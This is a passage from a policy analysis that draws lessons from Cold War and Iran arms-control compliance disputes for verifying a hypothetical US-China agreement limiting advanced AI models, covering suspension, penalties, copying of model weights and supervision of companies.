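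Some observers think the 9M729 dispute gave Russia and the United States an opportunity to leave the INF Treaty more than a reason to. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* quotes one commentator who thought both countries "seem inclined to let the INF Treaty collapse". SIPRI adds that Russia seemed in no hurry to clear up the ambiguity about the missile, which suggests that it valued either the missile or the doubt. But the United States had declined to end the treaty in 2007 and spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Once Russia deployed the missile, the ban restrained only the United States. The missile was probably a result of Russia's wish to leave the treaty, and it became one of the United States' reasons for leaving.

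Anderson and Nelson partly blame the treaty's rigid design. It had no expiry date, but its inspections stopped after 13 years, and it had no regular review at which the parties could consider new technology or other countries' missiles. Anderson and Nelson also suggest that the American delay in calling a meeting of the treaty's commission, and the long talks outside it, may have convinced Moscow that Washington was reluctant to impose consequences. They recommend regular reviews and inspections that last as long as the limits do.

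Reviews would have given Russia a lawful way to raise its complaint, but it is hard to see what change could have satisfied both sides. A mobile missile bought to deter China could also move west and threaten Europe. The CFE Treaty was more flexible, since its parties redrew the flank zones and negotiated a revised version, but it still collapsed. Anderson and Nelson themselves accept that Russia's hostility to agreements from that period would probably have endangered the INF Treaty whatever its design.

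An agreement is more likely to survive if the accused state can remedy the problem without giving up much. The Soviet Union had not finished the Krasnoyarsk radar, so it lost little by demolishing it. Iran could sell its surplus heavy water. Russia could have destroyed its 9M729 missiles, but it would have lost a weapon it wanted.

Keeping the dispute private seems to matter less. The United States publicly accused Moscow for years of violating the ABM Treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar, and the treaty survived, while many private discussions of the 9M729 missile failed to resolve that dispute. Private talks can still help a government back down without humiliation, but only if it is willing to back down.

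Outside powers can help with a remedy, as Oman did, or make a limit less attractive by not joining it. They can also add pressure, but Roberts notes that countries seldom punish a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Even NATO's European members at first treated the 9M729 missile more as a compliance problem than as a threat, according to Anderson and Nelson, and in late 2018 Germany asked for more time for diplomacy.

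Five disputes cannot establish a general rule, especially since four of them were between the same two countries. But they count against the idea that the seriousness of a violation decides whether an agreement survives. The Krasnoyarsk radar clearly breached a treaty that survived the dispute, whereas the Iran deal ended while Iran was complying.

### Would these conditions hold for AI?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. A disputed test score would weaken that confidence. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.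 If A's models were ahead when the limits took effect, B might sign but later see the agreement as Russia saw the INF Treaty.

AI differs most seriously from the older cases in how much a short lead could be worth. In the example above, a year of cheating was worth 5. If a year's lead in AI were worth 15, A and B would need a suspension of 60 years to deter cheating. At 17 or more, no suspension would be long enough, even for a government that cared as much about the distant future as about next year. The threat of losing the agreement does not deter a government that expects to win the race before the agreement resumes.

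A and B would then need penalties from outside the agreement. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring China into a mutual deal. Either country could also threaten to punish a later violation, for example with trade sanctions. Such a penalty would hurt the violator without freeing both sides to train whatever models they liked. But a false alarm would disrupt trade as well, and the country that depended less on trade would have less to lose by making accusations.

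Even a short suspension of limits on AI is risky because the models improve quickly. About six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission, and the United States could wait because the radar was not operating. OpenAI's models went from the company's High rating for hacking to its Critical rating in less than seven months. If A and B suspended their limits for two years, both might build models far above the old threshold, and resuming the limits would then achieve little. It would be safer to keep the limits in force and suspend a benefit, such as access to shared test results or part of the accused country's computing allowance.

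A would also struggle to confirm a remedy, because AI models are easy to copy. Satellites could show that the Soviet Union had demolished a radar, and inspectors could weigh heavy water in Oman, but B could delete Heron in front of A's inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Russia objected that the United States might reverse its changes to the launchers, and the same objection would apply to almost any promise to remove a model. A could more easily check that B's companies had stopped offering Heron to customers, or that a declared group of chips was idle. If B's company had already published Heron's weights, nobody could undo the release, and B could compensate only by accepting tighter limits on its next models.

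Releasing Heron would also shorten the time for private talks, because independent testers could then measure it and announce that it exceeds the limit. A and B could discuss an unreleased model in private for longer, but A would have less evidence about it. If a company in a country outside the agreement released a model as capable as Heron, A and B would have less reason to keep restricting their own, just as China's missiles gave Russia and the United States less reason to keep the INF ban.

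Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity may matter more for AI than for missiles. A government controls its own missile tests, but companies build most advanced AI models, so B would have to supervise them well enough to keep its promise. If Heron crossed the limit because a regulator lacked staff or a company hid its results, a severe penalty might fall on a government that had tried to prevent the breach. A would reasonably ask for evidence that B had tried, such as inspection records and fines, since a government that wanted to cheat could also blame a company.
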